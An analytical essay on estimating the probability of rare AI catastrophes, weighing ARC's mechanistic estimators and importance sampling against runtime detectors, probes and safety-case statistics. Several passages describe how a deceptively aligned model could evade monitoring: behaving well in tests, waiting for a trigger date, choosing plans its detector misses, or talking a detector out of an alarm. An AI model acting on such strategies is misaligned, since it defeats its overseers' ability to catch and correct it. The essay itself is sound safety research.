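The comparison could overstate the compute needed for an estimate, since ARC's figure is what it would tolerate rather than a forecast. Existing methods for single tokens use about 65,000 runs of the model, far less compute than almost any filter would need to check a billion outputs. The comparison could also understate the work involved, because after a high estimate the developer still has to fix a dangerous model, whereas the filter's figure includes blocking the outputs it flags.

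### Training a fast detector to imitate a slow one

Developers could also use the slow detector to train a fast one. They would run the slow detector on a large sample of outputs and train a small classifier or probe to predict its verdicts. If checking an output with the slow detector costs 100 times as much as producing one, labelling 70,000 outputs would cost as much as producing seven million, which is less than 1% of the cost of producing a billion.

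Training a fast detector to imitate a slow one already works for misuse. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the scores of a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that the probe was guarding. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe missed around 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Slower detectors also aren't always better. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model, at classifying content.

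This was possible because Anthropic could get harmful examples by generating requests about chemical weapons and hiring people to write jailbreaks. Developers can't get examples from a deceptively aligned model of the plans it would carry out later. The imitator's results could therefore match the slow detector's on every output in the sample but differ on the first real catastrophe.

ARC hopes that M's internal workings could fill the gap. In a simplified version of the problem, known as safe distillation, developers have a slow model they trust and a fast model they don't, which has learned to give the same answers. They need to detect when the fast model's answer differs from the slow model's, without taking the time to run the slow model. This may be possible because the fast model has learned to produce the right answers, so it probably contains the information needed to predict them.

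But it isn't clear how the slow model helps to find that information. Suppose the slow model checks a bridge design by simulating the load on every beam, while the fast one has learned to recognise sound designs without simulating them. They agree on almost every bridge, but there may be no part of the fast model's computation that corresponds to any step of the simulation. Without such a correspondence, we can't explain why they usually agree or predict when they won't. The problem gets worse if the slow model searches the web, runs experiments or asks people, because the agreement then depends on facts about the world that aren't in either network.

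I find this doubt fairly persuasive for the kind of detector ARC describes. If someone did solve the problem, though, k would fall to almost zero, and the objector could get a deliberative detector's judgement with only as much compute as a probe uses.

### Checking only some outputs

A developer who can't afford to check everything could check a random sample. Checking one output in a hundred divides the cost by a hundred but limits recall to 1%. In the standard example, 99 of the 100 catastrophes would go unexamined. Spot checks make sense for faults that a developer can tolerate for a while and then repair, but not for catastrophes.

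It would be better to check only the outputs that need it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, a 2025 paper in learning theory, studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help a limited number of times. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. It tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent can also apply what it learns from one input to similar inputs.

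The paper proves two main results about this agent:

- In general, any algorithm either asks for help at a linear rate, so that the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of rounds, or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe.
- If the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard online model, where examples arrive one at a time, there is an algorithm for which both the rate of asking and the regret (the shortfall in performance) approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

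The second algorithm mostly behaves like an ordinary learner but requests help when an input is very different from earlier ones.

If we put the slow detector in the mentor's place, the first result supports ARC, because the cost of checking keeps growing with N. The second supports the objector, because the share of outputs that need checking could shrink towards nothing. (The fit isn't exact. A mentor shows the agent what to do, while C only judges what M has done.)

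The favourable result applies to an agent that follows the algorithm and asks for a check when it should. A deceptively aligned model has no reason to ask, so something outside the model would have to choose which outputs to check. Checking only the outputs from unfamiliar inputs could miss a catastrophe, because Hilton's model that waits for the year 2032 could behave perfectly on one prompt and disastrously on another that differs only in its date. The second prompt would be skipped because it resembles the first. The theorem also describes what happens as the number of rounds grows, so a developer can't use it to work out how many checks a particular billion outputs will need.

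With a fixed budget, it makes sense to check the outputs most likely to be catastrophic. That requires estimating that probability for each output, and the estimates have to be good for the outputs that look safe, because nobody will check them.

### Stopping an output midway

A filter that waits for the complete output also keeps the user waiting. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor on partial answers so that it could check text as it appeared and stop a harmful answer early. On average it needed only the first 18% of an answer. It scored above 0.95 on macro F1, a measure that combines missed detections with false alarms and averages over the harmful and harmless classes. That score is good for moderating a chat service but far too low for preventing catastrophes.

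To stop a harmful answer early, a detector has to judge it before it is complete. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built predicts after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. Small delays in cutting it off matter. One attacker seemed to have broken the prototype completely, until Anthropic found that a bug had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

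The newer probe relies less on prediction. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to a recipe for a weapon and the other to homework. Standard training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that the probe can score that paragraph as harmless and respond when the harmful part appears. This works when the harm is visible in the text, but it wouldn't work for a plan in which every step looks routine and only the combination is fatal. An agent may have carried out half of such a plan before there is anything to recognise.

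For a plan like that, the filter needs the probability that the rest will turn out badly. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, make this explicit. They define V as the probability that the finished output will be safe, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and forbid any next token that would take V below a threshold c. They also prove a limit on unnecessary interventions. Averaged over prompts, it says that the share of safe outputs the filter disturbs is at most

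c/(1 − c) · p/(1 − p),

where p is again one in ten million.

If the filter steps in only when a bad ending is more likely than a good one, c is 0.5 and the filter disturbs at most one safe output in ten million. But a developer worried about catastrophes would want it to step in at a much lower risk. If it steps in once the risk passes one in a million, c is 0.999999 and the limit rises to about 10% of safe outputs. Partway through an output, the filter would also have to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred million, and no feasible number of test runs could establish that it can.

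The guarantee holds for the true V but can fail for a learned approximation. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use a set of outputs known to be safe to adjust the threshold. This restores the limit on unnecessary interventions but gives no guarantee about missed catastrophes, which matter most here.

So this way of avoiding the delay still requires a probability estimate. It differs from the one ARC wants, because the filter needs a fresh estimate at every step, while a release decision needs a single number for the whole of D. But the two are closely related, because before M has written anything, 1 − V is the probability that M will fail on that prompt, and the average of 1 − V over D is p. A developer who could compute V accurately for tiny risks would have much of what they need to estimate the probability of rare failures, though any sample of D would still miss failures confined to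 very rare prompts.

### Detectors that are still too expensive

The objection that checking every output is too expensive fails for classifiers and probes, which add 1% to compute. A developer who thinks such a detector is good enough to use for estimating the probability of rare failures has no financial reason not to run it on every output.

The cost objection also fails for a slow detector when there are few outputs to check. If the engineering assistant handles 10,000 projects a year, a detector with k = 100 costs as much as a million ordinary outputs, which is cheap for designs that someone is going to build. Even a busy model may produce few outputs that could do much damage directly. If one in 10,000 sends instructions to a laboratory or a power station, a simple rule can send those to the deliberative detector, which then adds only 1% to the bill. But like any first stage, the rule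 can miss dangerous outputs. If a catastrophe starts with persuasive text to an ordinary user, the deliberative detector would never check that text.

Spending more money doesn't always make checking faster. If the detector's reasoning takes 100 times as long as M's, checking an output that took ten seconds to write takes almost 17 minutes. Running several copies of the detector in parallel speeds up only the parts of the work that don't depend on each other, and it can't shorten a physical experiment. An engineer can wait 17 minutes for a design review, but a person in conversation or a system controlling machinery can't. This delay was Christiano's original difficulty with the human oracle.

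The reply about cost and delay therefore applies only to the deliberative detectors that ARC describes, when they guard a model that handles heavy traffic or has to act quickly. Even there, it would fail if someone found a first stage that takes little compute and has very high recall, or a way to train a fast detector that is reliable on catastrophes absent from its training data. Both look hard at present, so I think the reply holds for these detectors.

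## Whether the estimate can be computed when the detector is slow and elaborate

A developer whose detector takes too much compute to run on every output has a good reason to want an estimate. But the estimate is of the probability that the model M and the detector C together return 1, so a method that analyses a model's internals has to analyse C as well as M. The amount to analyse grows with the length of C's reasoning.

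A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2024 post on tail risk questioned whether the estimate can be computed when the detector is elaborate. Suppose the detector C is one forward pass of a weak model, which reads M's output once and gives a verdict without intermediate reasoning. Running C on every output would then take little compute and solve most of the problem, though not all of it, so the estimate looks unnecessary. If C instead deliberates at length, filtering takes a lot of compute, but the estimate may be impossible to compute. ARC had described its methods for a single pass through a network, and it isn't clear that they extend to thousands of passes with experiments in between.

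The argument doesn't account for detectors that take little compute and are too weak to use as filters but could still support an estimate. ARC didn't rely on this gap. It replied that it expects real detectors to be neural networks working with things like Python and the scientific literature, so it has to show that an estimate is possible with an elaborate detector.

### Following the detector's reasoning

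ARC's 2024 post sketches a way to estimate the probability without samples. The method starts with a probability distribution over inputs, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. It calculates how the first layer of M changes that distribution, then approximates the result with another bell curve that has the same averages and the same correlations between activations. It repeats this for each remaining layer of M and then for each layer of C. The distribution at the last layer gives an estimate of the probability that C returns 1.

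Another commenter objected that a detector that runs a weak model many times has far more layers than M. If the detector is a model with 100 layers and it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the estimator has to handle five million layers. If each layer multiplies the estimator's error by 1.0001, the error grows by 1% over a single pass, but by a factor of about 10²¹⁷ over the whole chain of reasoning. ARC replied that errors needn't grow like this. It argued that a model doesn't get worse as its reasoning gets longer, so something in the model must stop small disturbances from building up, and a good estimator would capture that. ARC accepts that such an estimator would probably have to track high-level properties of the reasoning instead of individual activations.

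Reasoning in words is also harder to analyse than a single pass. At each step the model turns its activations into one token, and a tiny change in the scores can change that token and everything after it. As the first commenter pointed out, a useful detector also has to detect warning signs and then dismiss them if the output is harmless. For a single pass, it may be possible to show that the activations stay out of some dangerous region. But in a chain of reasoning they will often enter that region ("this valve setting could cause an explosion") and leave it again ("but the tank is empty"), so the estimator has to calculate how often they don't leave.

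One of ARC's two answers is that most of the difficulty may already arise in estimating through a single pass of the network. That probably requires the estimator to form abstractions over the concepts the network uses, and following a chain of reasoning would require similar abstractions.

The other answer is about detectors made of several models that send each other notes. Some of the facts that decide the verdict are inside the models, some are in the notes, and some are spread across both. But a note can affect the verdict only if a model reads and uses it. An estimator that included an accurate account of how each model uses the notes it reads would therefore have much of the information it needs.

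Both answers seem plausible, and the length of M's own computation is another reason to accept them. An engineering assistant runs about 2,000 passes to write a plan of 2,000 tokens, so the estimator has thousands of steps to follow even if C is a single pass. A deliberative detector mostly adds more steps of the same kind. But this only shows that fast detectors are harder to handle than they look. If a single pass is already very hard, nobody will have an estimate for a deliberative detector until someone solves that problem. ARC's side of the discussion conceded that it was "overall not that likely" that everything would work out as hoped.

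### Single tokens in small models

The Alignment Research Center's 2024 experiments avoided the problem of an elaborate detector, because their detector, C, only compared one token with a target. The models were small, with one, two or four layers. The researchers chose 256 target tokens for each of eight input distributions, which included strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code ending in a colon, random English words, and capital letters after "He screamed:". The tokens' true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so about 65,000 runs of ordinary sampling would produce, on average, between 0.00007 and 0.7 hits per token.

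They compared four methods:

- One form of importance sampling makes each input token more or less likely according to how much it raises the target's score on average. It treats the tokens as independent of each other, so it would miss a target that becomes likely only when the last two input tokens match.
- Another form takes a random walk through possible inputs. It changes one token at a time and tends to move towards inputs on which the target scores higher.
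- The other two methods are forms of activation extrapolation, one splitting the activations and the other fitting a bell curve.

Both forms of importance sampling beat both forms of activation extrapolation. The random walk did better on the larger models, and the method that treats tokens separately did better on the smaller ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Splitting the activations beat fitting a bell curve, which barely beat giving the same well-chosen answer every time. The ranking varied a fair amount between distributions.

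ARC is still more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger C. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one particular string is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that string's probability as zero. But someone who knows that the function behaves like a random one can estimate the probability at 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding such an input.

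These experiments would be hard to repeat with a deliberative detector. Both forms of importance sampling use the target token's score to measure whether they are getting closer, and a detector that returns only 0 or 1 gives no such signal. A developer could use the detector's stated probability of a catastrophe instead, but a confident detector may give almost the same number for every harmless output. Checking the estimates would also be hard. The researchers found the true probabilities by taking many more samples, which requires billions of runs for an event with probability 10⁻⁹. If C takes 100 times as much compute as M, each billion runs takes about as much compute as 100 billion ordinary outputs.

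### Making harmful outputs more common

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers in a paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They estimate something slightly different, the probability that a language model's answer to a given prompt is harmful. The answer can vary because the model usually picks its tokens partly at random. Their tests use benchmarks for misuse and misalignment, where a harmful answer is usually much less serious than a catastrophe.

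They create unsafe versions of the model, which give harmful answers much more often, and sample answers from them. They then weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. For example, it can estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. This is useful, but ordinary testing can also estimate a probability that small with several thousand runs.

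Importance sampling largely avoids the dilemma about detectors because it only runs C on each sample and records the verdict, without analysing C. C can therefore reason at any length and use any tools. If running C takes 100 times as much compute as running M, checking 500 samples takes about as much compute as producing 50,000 ordinary outputs.

But the unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose M would sabotage a bridge design with a subtle error in the load calculations, while the unsafe version openly proposes bridges that will fall down. Most of the harmful samples would be designs M would almost never suggest, so their weights would be tiny and the estimate would usually be far too low.

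Long outputs make the estimate unreliable even when the two versions fail in similar ways, because the weight of an answer is a product of one ratio for every token. If the ratios are independent and the logarithm of each typically varies by 0.1, the logarithm of the weight typically varies by 10 over 10,000 tokens. Weights would then commonly differ by a factor of more than 20,000, and a few samples would dominate the estimate.

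### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center wants to use the network's structure to estimate the probability of failures that no sample contains. In an example from its 2025 plan, analysis of the detector C shows that it returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and analysis of the model M and the input distribution D shows that the conditions are independent. If each holds one time in a million, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this probability, but estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million runs in total.

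The general conjecture behind this plan is the matching sampling principle. It holds that every type of network has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling, if it receives a short explanation of the particular network's structure. "At least as well" means that the estimator takes no longer than about n runs of the network and satisfies, on average,

(estimate − true value)² ≤ variance/n,

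where the variance is that of the network's output and the right-hand side is the expected squared error from n random samples. The "network" here is M and C combined, so a slower C gives the estimator more time.

An explanation could just state the answer. To prevent this, ARC adds a second input, called the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen contexts. A short explanation can't contain the answers for every context.

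The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but the idea is that the estimator should never assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, the available explanation suggests an average output of 0, and 100 random inputs all give 1. Sampling would suggest an average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 checked inputs as 1 and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. This is reasonable, though counterintuitive, if the model might behave well on exactly the inputs that people check. If the network does return 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer.

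Matching sampling isn't enough for rare catastrophes. If C flags a tiny fraction p of outputs, the variance is about p, so the permitted squared error is about p/n. An estimate of zero has a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever p is below about 1/n. An estimator could therefore match sampling on a one-in-a-billion catastrophe by always returning zero. ARC needs an estimator that does much better than sampling. It expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, but this is a further conjecture.

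### Shared causes and consistency checks

The example with three conditions relies heavily on their being independent, which is least likely in the cases that matter. If the conditions are signs of sabotage, for instance, a model that sabotages a project might produce all three at once. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

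A commenter on the 2024 post gave a similar example, in which a model plans to misbehave once somebody factors RSA-2048 and runs several checks to make sure nobody is fooling it. If there are ten checks, and all ten pass on the same one input in a million, an estimator that treats them as independent will put the probability that they all pass at 10⁻⁶⁰ instead of 10⁻⁶. That is lower than any realistic figure for a benign model. The commenter expected this pattern to be common, because networks often combine many pieces of evidence that have a single cause.

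ARC agrees that an estimator has to account for such structure, and that no efficient method could do so for every possible function. Suppose, for example, that a logic formula has 100 clauses, each true for seven out of eight random settings of its variables. If the clauses are independent, all of them are true with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. But if one variable appears in every clause and makes each clause true whenever it is true, at least half of all settings satisfy the formula. Someone who had watched the formula being written might know about the repeated variable. ARC similarly hopes that an algorithm could track M's training and record the structure that training produces in M.

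Approximations can also create false alarms, especially when the detector is deliberative. ARC describes a small network that computes the answer to the same complicated yes-or-no question twice and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. But the layer-by-layer method doesn't preserve the information that both answers come from the same question, so it models them as two independent coin flips and predicts that they will disagree half the time.

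ARC's deliberative detector would look for contradictions in M's answers. This makes it better at catching lies but also makes its behaviour harder to estimate. M's answers about a pump, for example, may agree because they all come from the same knowledge of the pump. An estimator that doesn't account for this shared source will predict contradictions that never happen, and count each one as an alarm. If it predicts one such contradiction per million outputs, the estimate can't reveal a deceptive model that triggers C once in ten billion.

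ARC concluded that estimates should come from summary properties, such as averages and correlations, even if no actual distribution has exactly those properties. It found that forbidding the estimator from considering impossible combinations of activations is too strict. Suppose a function is equally likely to return 0 on all N of its inputs or to return 1 on exactly one of them, and nobody can efficiently tell which. A sensible estimate of the probability of a 1 is 1/(2N), but an estimator that considers only activations that some real input produces must return zero unless it finds an input on which the function returns 1.

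### Results on random and trained networks

ARC has since had some success with estimators that don't rely on samples. In 2025 it reported an algorithm that is competitive with sampling at estimating how much of a space satisfies many randomly chosen linear conditions at once. It extended the algorithm to related problems, such as estimating the probability that a random setting satisfies a random logic formula. It also reported progress on multilayer perceptrons with random weights, the simplest kind of multi-layer neural network, and on trained two-layer perceptrons.

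By 2026, the Alignment Research Center had an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons that can estimate the average output more efficiently than sampling. It describes the distribution of inputs by its cumulants, which are the average, the variance, and further numbers that capture finer details of the distribution's shape. It then calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. Including more cumulants usually makes the estimate more accurate.

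This is an advance over methods that only fit a bell curve, but still far from estimating how often an engineering assistant suggests a doomsday device. The inputs are drawn from a bell curve instead of being text, and the output is an average instead of the probability of a rare event. An additive error of one in a million would be excellent for most averages but useless for estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The accuracy also holds on average over networks with random weights, and a deceptively aligned model could be an exception because training has shaped it into an unusual network.

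ARC knows that learned structure is the main gap. Its 2026 account says the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find such structure and pass it to an estimator, and that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag". ARC has yet to extend the work to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

Elaborate detectors could cause a further difficulty if the estimate requires a record of training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore doubts that finished weights are enough to compute the estimate, and wants to record structure during training. The calculation includes C's weights too, so if C consists of copies of GPT-5, it may require a record of GPT-5's training as well as M's, and only OpenAI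 could have recorded GPT-5's.

### Web searches and people

A mechanistic estimator needs a mathematical description of everything it analyses. M and C can be networks, and D can be a network that turns random numbers into prompts. How often M triggers C is then a precise mathematical question, even though nobody can define catastrophe with a formula. The question is no longer mathematically precise if C looks something up on the web or asks a chemist, because nobody has a formula for the reply. The same problem arises if M uses a search engine or talks to people.

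ARC's 2024 reply suggested handling M's Python code by replacing its output with what M expects the output to be, or by learning from experience how such code tends to behave. ARC's 2026 account covers the outside world more generally. Analysing a network can't reveal how often people ask for homework help, for example, so developers have to measure it. ARC accepts this because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to developers, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has optimised the outside world in that way. Developers can therefore learn about it from samples, as long as they analyse the model mechanistically.

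This division is sensible for common questions, but it brings back the original problem for rare ones. A sample of 10,000 search results will almost certainly miss a page that appears once in a billion searches, and a deceptively aligned model might misbehave only when it sees that page. M also chooses what to search for and whom to ask, so the replies depend on the model under suspicion.

A developer could replace the web with a fixed archive, and the chemist with a language model. The question would then be precise again, but the answer would describe how M behaves with these substitutes. The substitution changes D, and *Where did D go?* has already criticised ARC's results for fixing D in advance.

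Importance sampling doesn't need a formula for the search engine's replies. If M and its unsafe version send the same query, each reply is equally likely for both, so its probability cancels out of the weights. But the developer would have to let a deliberately unsafe model use the tools. Nobody should do that with a real laboratory or power station, so the samples would have to come from a simulation too.

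### What a developer could compute today

The dilemma therefore holds for methods that analyse C's reasoning, but not for importance sampling. The lowest probability that importance sampling can estimate depends mostly on the number of samples. The table below assumes that C takes 100 times as much compute as M and that the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p, starting from the 500 that Angell and colleagues used at 10⁻⁴. Nobody has shown that their reduction in samples holds at much lower probabilities.

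| Probability of a harmful answer to one prompt | Samples | Cost, in ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 500 | about 50,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 500,000 | about 50 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 500 million | about 50 billion |

Running the same detector as a filter on a billion outputs would take as much compute as generating 100 billion ordinary outputs. Even the bottom row takes less compute than that, and the middle row takes far less. But these figures are for a single prompt. If failures occur only on one prompt in a million, the developer also has to find those prompts, and making M less safe doesn't find them.

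An estimate can therefore be useful even when nobody knows how to compute it. If the detector is deliberative and traffic is heavy, checking every output takes too much compute, so the filter doesn't make the estimate redundant. A developer may be able to get an estimate if the failures appear often enough in an unsafe version of M. But if a deceptively aligned model's failures never appear in any sample, the developer would need something like ARC's mechanistic estimator, and no one has built one that works on a trained language model, even with a detector that is fast to run.

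## Evidence needed before a model is released

A runtime filter works only while the model is running, so its log is still empty when someone decides whether to run the model. In the discussion of the 2024 post on tail risk from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a reply from ARC's side said that the main thing monitoring can't do is give developers a model that they believe is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

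That belief is needed even if the filter would stop the catastrophes, partly because the filter may not be deployed everywhere the model is. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts publishing a model's weights as one kind of deployment, alongside access through the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public, anyone can run M without C, so the evidence for safety has to be about M alone.

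The developer also needs some evidence about p to know whether the filter is good enough for this model. Suppose the developer will accept an expected 0.01 uncaught catastrophes in a billion outputs. A filter with a recall of 0.9999 meets that standard only if p is at most one in ten million. Without a filter, p would have to be at most one in 100 billion.

### What clean tests can show

The usual evidence is a series of tests in which nothing goes wrong. If M fails with probability p on each of n independent runs, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance is about 5% when np is 3. So after n runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

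| Clean runs | Upper limit on p | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |
| 300 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 |

Meeting the developer's standard by testing alone takes 300 test runs for every run in deployment. This ratio is the same for small and large deployments, so testing less ambitious products doesn't help.

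The upper limit isn't a best guess, because a model that never fails would produce the same clean record. How reassuring the record is depends on what else could have produced it. Suppose the developer thinks M is equally likely to be benign, with practically no chance of catastrophe, or deceptively aligned, with a p of one in ten million. A million clean runs are almost certain if M is benign and about 90% likely if it's deceptive, so the developer's probability that M is deceptive should fall only from 50% to 47.5%. If the alternative were a model that fails once in 10,000 runs, the same clean record would nearly rule it out.

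If the developer also had a rare-failure estimate that could tell the two kinds of model apart 99 times in 100, a low estimate would reduce the 47.5% to just under 1%. ARC wants roughly this kind of estimate, but nobody can yet compute one for such a model.

The 3/n rule also has conditions. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) think random testing of software for nuclear plants and aircraft can give credible evidence for failure rates down to about one in 10,000, provided that testers draw their cases with exactly the probabilities of real operation and have a sound way to tell whether the system behaved correctly.

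Both conditions are doubtful for M. If M can recognise tests, its behaviour in them may not predict its behaviour afterwards. The testers also rely on C to recognise failures. If C has recall r and gives no false alarms, n clean runs show that rp is below 3/n, so p is below 3/(rn). With the one-in-a-million recall that ARC might accept, a million clean runs would give an upper limit of 3 on p, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

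### Testing the filter instead

The objector has a good answer, which is that the developer can test the filter on catastrophic outputs produced for that purpose. Nearly every run of M is uneventful, but the developer could hire people to write plans for doomsday devices, or train a deliberately unsafe model to produce them, and count how many C misses. The earlier arithmetic showed that about 30,000 such outputs with no misses would support a recall of 0.9999, and 30,000 is far fewer than 300 billion.

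Recall alone isn't enough, however. If the developer knows nothing about p, M might attempt a catastrophe every time it runs, and the only guarantee is N · (1 − r), or 100,000 uncaught catastrophes in a billion outputs. No sane developer would release a model like that, but the reason is that ordinary testing would have exposed it. The objector needs evidence about M as well, just not very much of it:

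| Evidence | Expected uncaught catastrophes it allows in a billion outputs |
|---|---|
| Recall of 0.9999, model untested | 100,000 |
| No filter, 1 million clean runs | 3,000 |
| Recall of 0.9999 and 1 million clean runs | 0.3 |
| Recall of 0.9999 and 30 million clean runs | 0.01 |

Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. Littlewood and Rushby quote the slogan "multiply the claims and add the doubts" for this rule.

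The bottom row meets the developer's standard without any of ARC's methods. It requires thirty million runs, which would use as much compute as three billion ordinary outputs if C takes 100 times as much compute as M. A large company could pay for that. If this reading of the numbers is right, the developer can release M with the filter without estimating the probability of rare failures.

Both kinds of test depend on C. Suppose all of M's catastrophes are a kind of sabotage that C can't detect, and the people who make the test examples haven't thought of it. C then gets a perfect score on those examples. The 30 million runs of M also look clean, because C is used to check them. Once M is in use, C misses every attempt at sabotage. Because the same blind spot affects both tests, multiplying the two limits makes the result look far safer than it is.

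### Safety systems that fail together

Nuclear engineers dealt with a version of this problem at Sizewell B, a British power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, while the secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler. The reactor is in danger only if both fail when needed. The engineers couldn't plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement was that the primary system fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed.

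If the secondary system also failed once in 1,000 demands, both systems could still fail together much more often than once in a million demands, the product of their failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some demands are harder to handle than others, so a failure by one system is evidence that the demand was hard. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, each system independently fails on a tenth of the hard demands, and neither ever fails on an easy one. Each system then fails once in 1,000 demands overall. But both fail on one hard demand in 100, which is one demand in 10,000, or a hundred times the product. In general, the probability that both fail is the product plus a covariance, which is large when both systems tend to fail on the same demands.

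Littlewood and Rushby get round this by asking a different question about the second system. Instead of asking how often it fails, they ask whether it could ever fail at all. They call it perfect if it would never fail, however long it ran. Let P₁ be the probability that the first system fails on a random demand, and P₂ the probability that the second system isn't perfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P₁ · P₂.

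The pair can fail only if the first system fails and the second is imperfect. The proof makes the very pessimistic assumption that an imperfect second system fails whenever the first one does. With this assumption, the covariance no longer matters. Perfection is a property of the second system as a whole, so it is the same on every demand, and a failure by the first system gives no information about it.

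That leaves faults common to both systems, such as a mistake in the safety requirements themselves. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability q for these and assume that they always lead to failure. The total is then

q + (1 − q) · P₁ · P₂.

In their example, q is 10⁻⁵, P₁ is 10⁻³ and P₂ is 10⁻², which gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the engineers improved both systems until P₁ and P₂ were 10⁻⁴, P₁ × P₂ would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay just above 10⁻⁵ because of q. British assessors commonly reject claims of a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and Littlewood and Rushby interpret this as an allowance for such doubts.

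The objector's case is strongest if the filter might be perfect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the filter has any blind spot. Ignoring shared faults, the chance that even one catastrophe gets through is then at most 1%, however many outputs M produces, so the developer doesn't need to know p.

A check for one forbidden token might qualify, because an engineer can verify that line of code. For aircraft, Littlewood and Rushby suggest simple monitors that engineers either prove correct or generate automatically from a formal statement of the safety property. C can be a well-defined function too, but engineers can't prove it correct because nobody has a formal statement of what it ought to flag.

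A learned detector does even worse, because a single missed test example shows that it is imperfect. P₂ is then 1, so the bound is P₁ and the detector does nothing to lower it. This understates the value of a detector that catches 99.99% of catastrophes, but to give it any credit the developer has to treat M and C as two fallible systems and know how their failures are related. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, likewise restrict the simple product to cases where the second system is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

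There are good reasons to expect M and C to fail on the same outputs. M may make a dangerous mistake in a plan that involves unfamiliar chemistry, and C may be unable to assess that plan, especially if both were trained on the same chemistry texts. A deceptively aligned M could also choose plans because C would miss them. In the standard example, p is one in ten million and C's measured recall is 0.9999, so multiplying p by the miss rate of 0.0001 gives an expected 0.01 uncaught catastrophes in a billion outputs. If a tenth of M's catastrophes are of a kind that C always misses, the expected number is about 10.

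Even a simple, separate monitor can depend on the system it checks. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. A fault had stopped the fuel computer's commands from reaching the pumps. Another component monitored the fuel level independently, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and one of them counted as healthy. A detector that questions M about its plan, as ARC's would, could fail in a similar way if M's answers can make it cancel an alarm.

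### A filter with too few misses to count

Redwood Research's 2022 injury filter made so few mistakes on ordinary text that the team couldn't measure its error rate properly.

Redwood trained four versions of the classifier, adding a new kind of adversarial example each time. Each version missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in the test set.

With two misses, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about one in 10,000 to three in 1,000. The test therefore couldn't show whether the extra training had made the filter better, worse or no different on ordinary text. Two people labelled each of the 100,033 snippets and a third settled disagreements, so the test took more than 200,000 human judgements. Ziegler and colleagues call this way of measuring a very robust classifier "very expensive".

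In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler says the team had hoped for "many nines of reliability" and found the results "a little bit disappointing". He loosely matches the team's two measurements to two strategies a deceptively aligned model could follow. Such a model could wait for a clear sign that it has been deployed, and the human attacks on the classifier were meant to capture that kind of sudden change. Or it could fail at random, but very rarely. Measurements on ordinary text are relevant to this second strategy, but the team ran out of data for them.

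To address this, Ziegler and colleagues suggest techniques similar to adaptive multi-level splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. A developer who tests the filter instead of the model may therefore still want to estimate the probability of rare failures in the filter.

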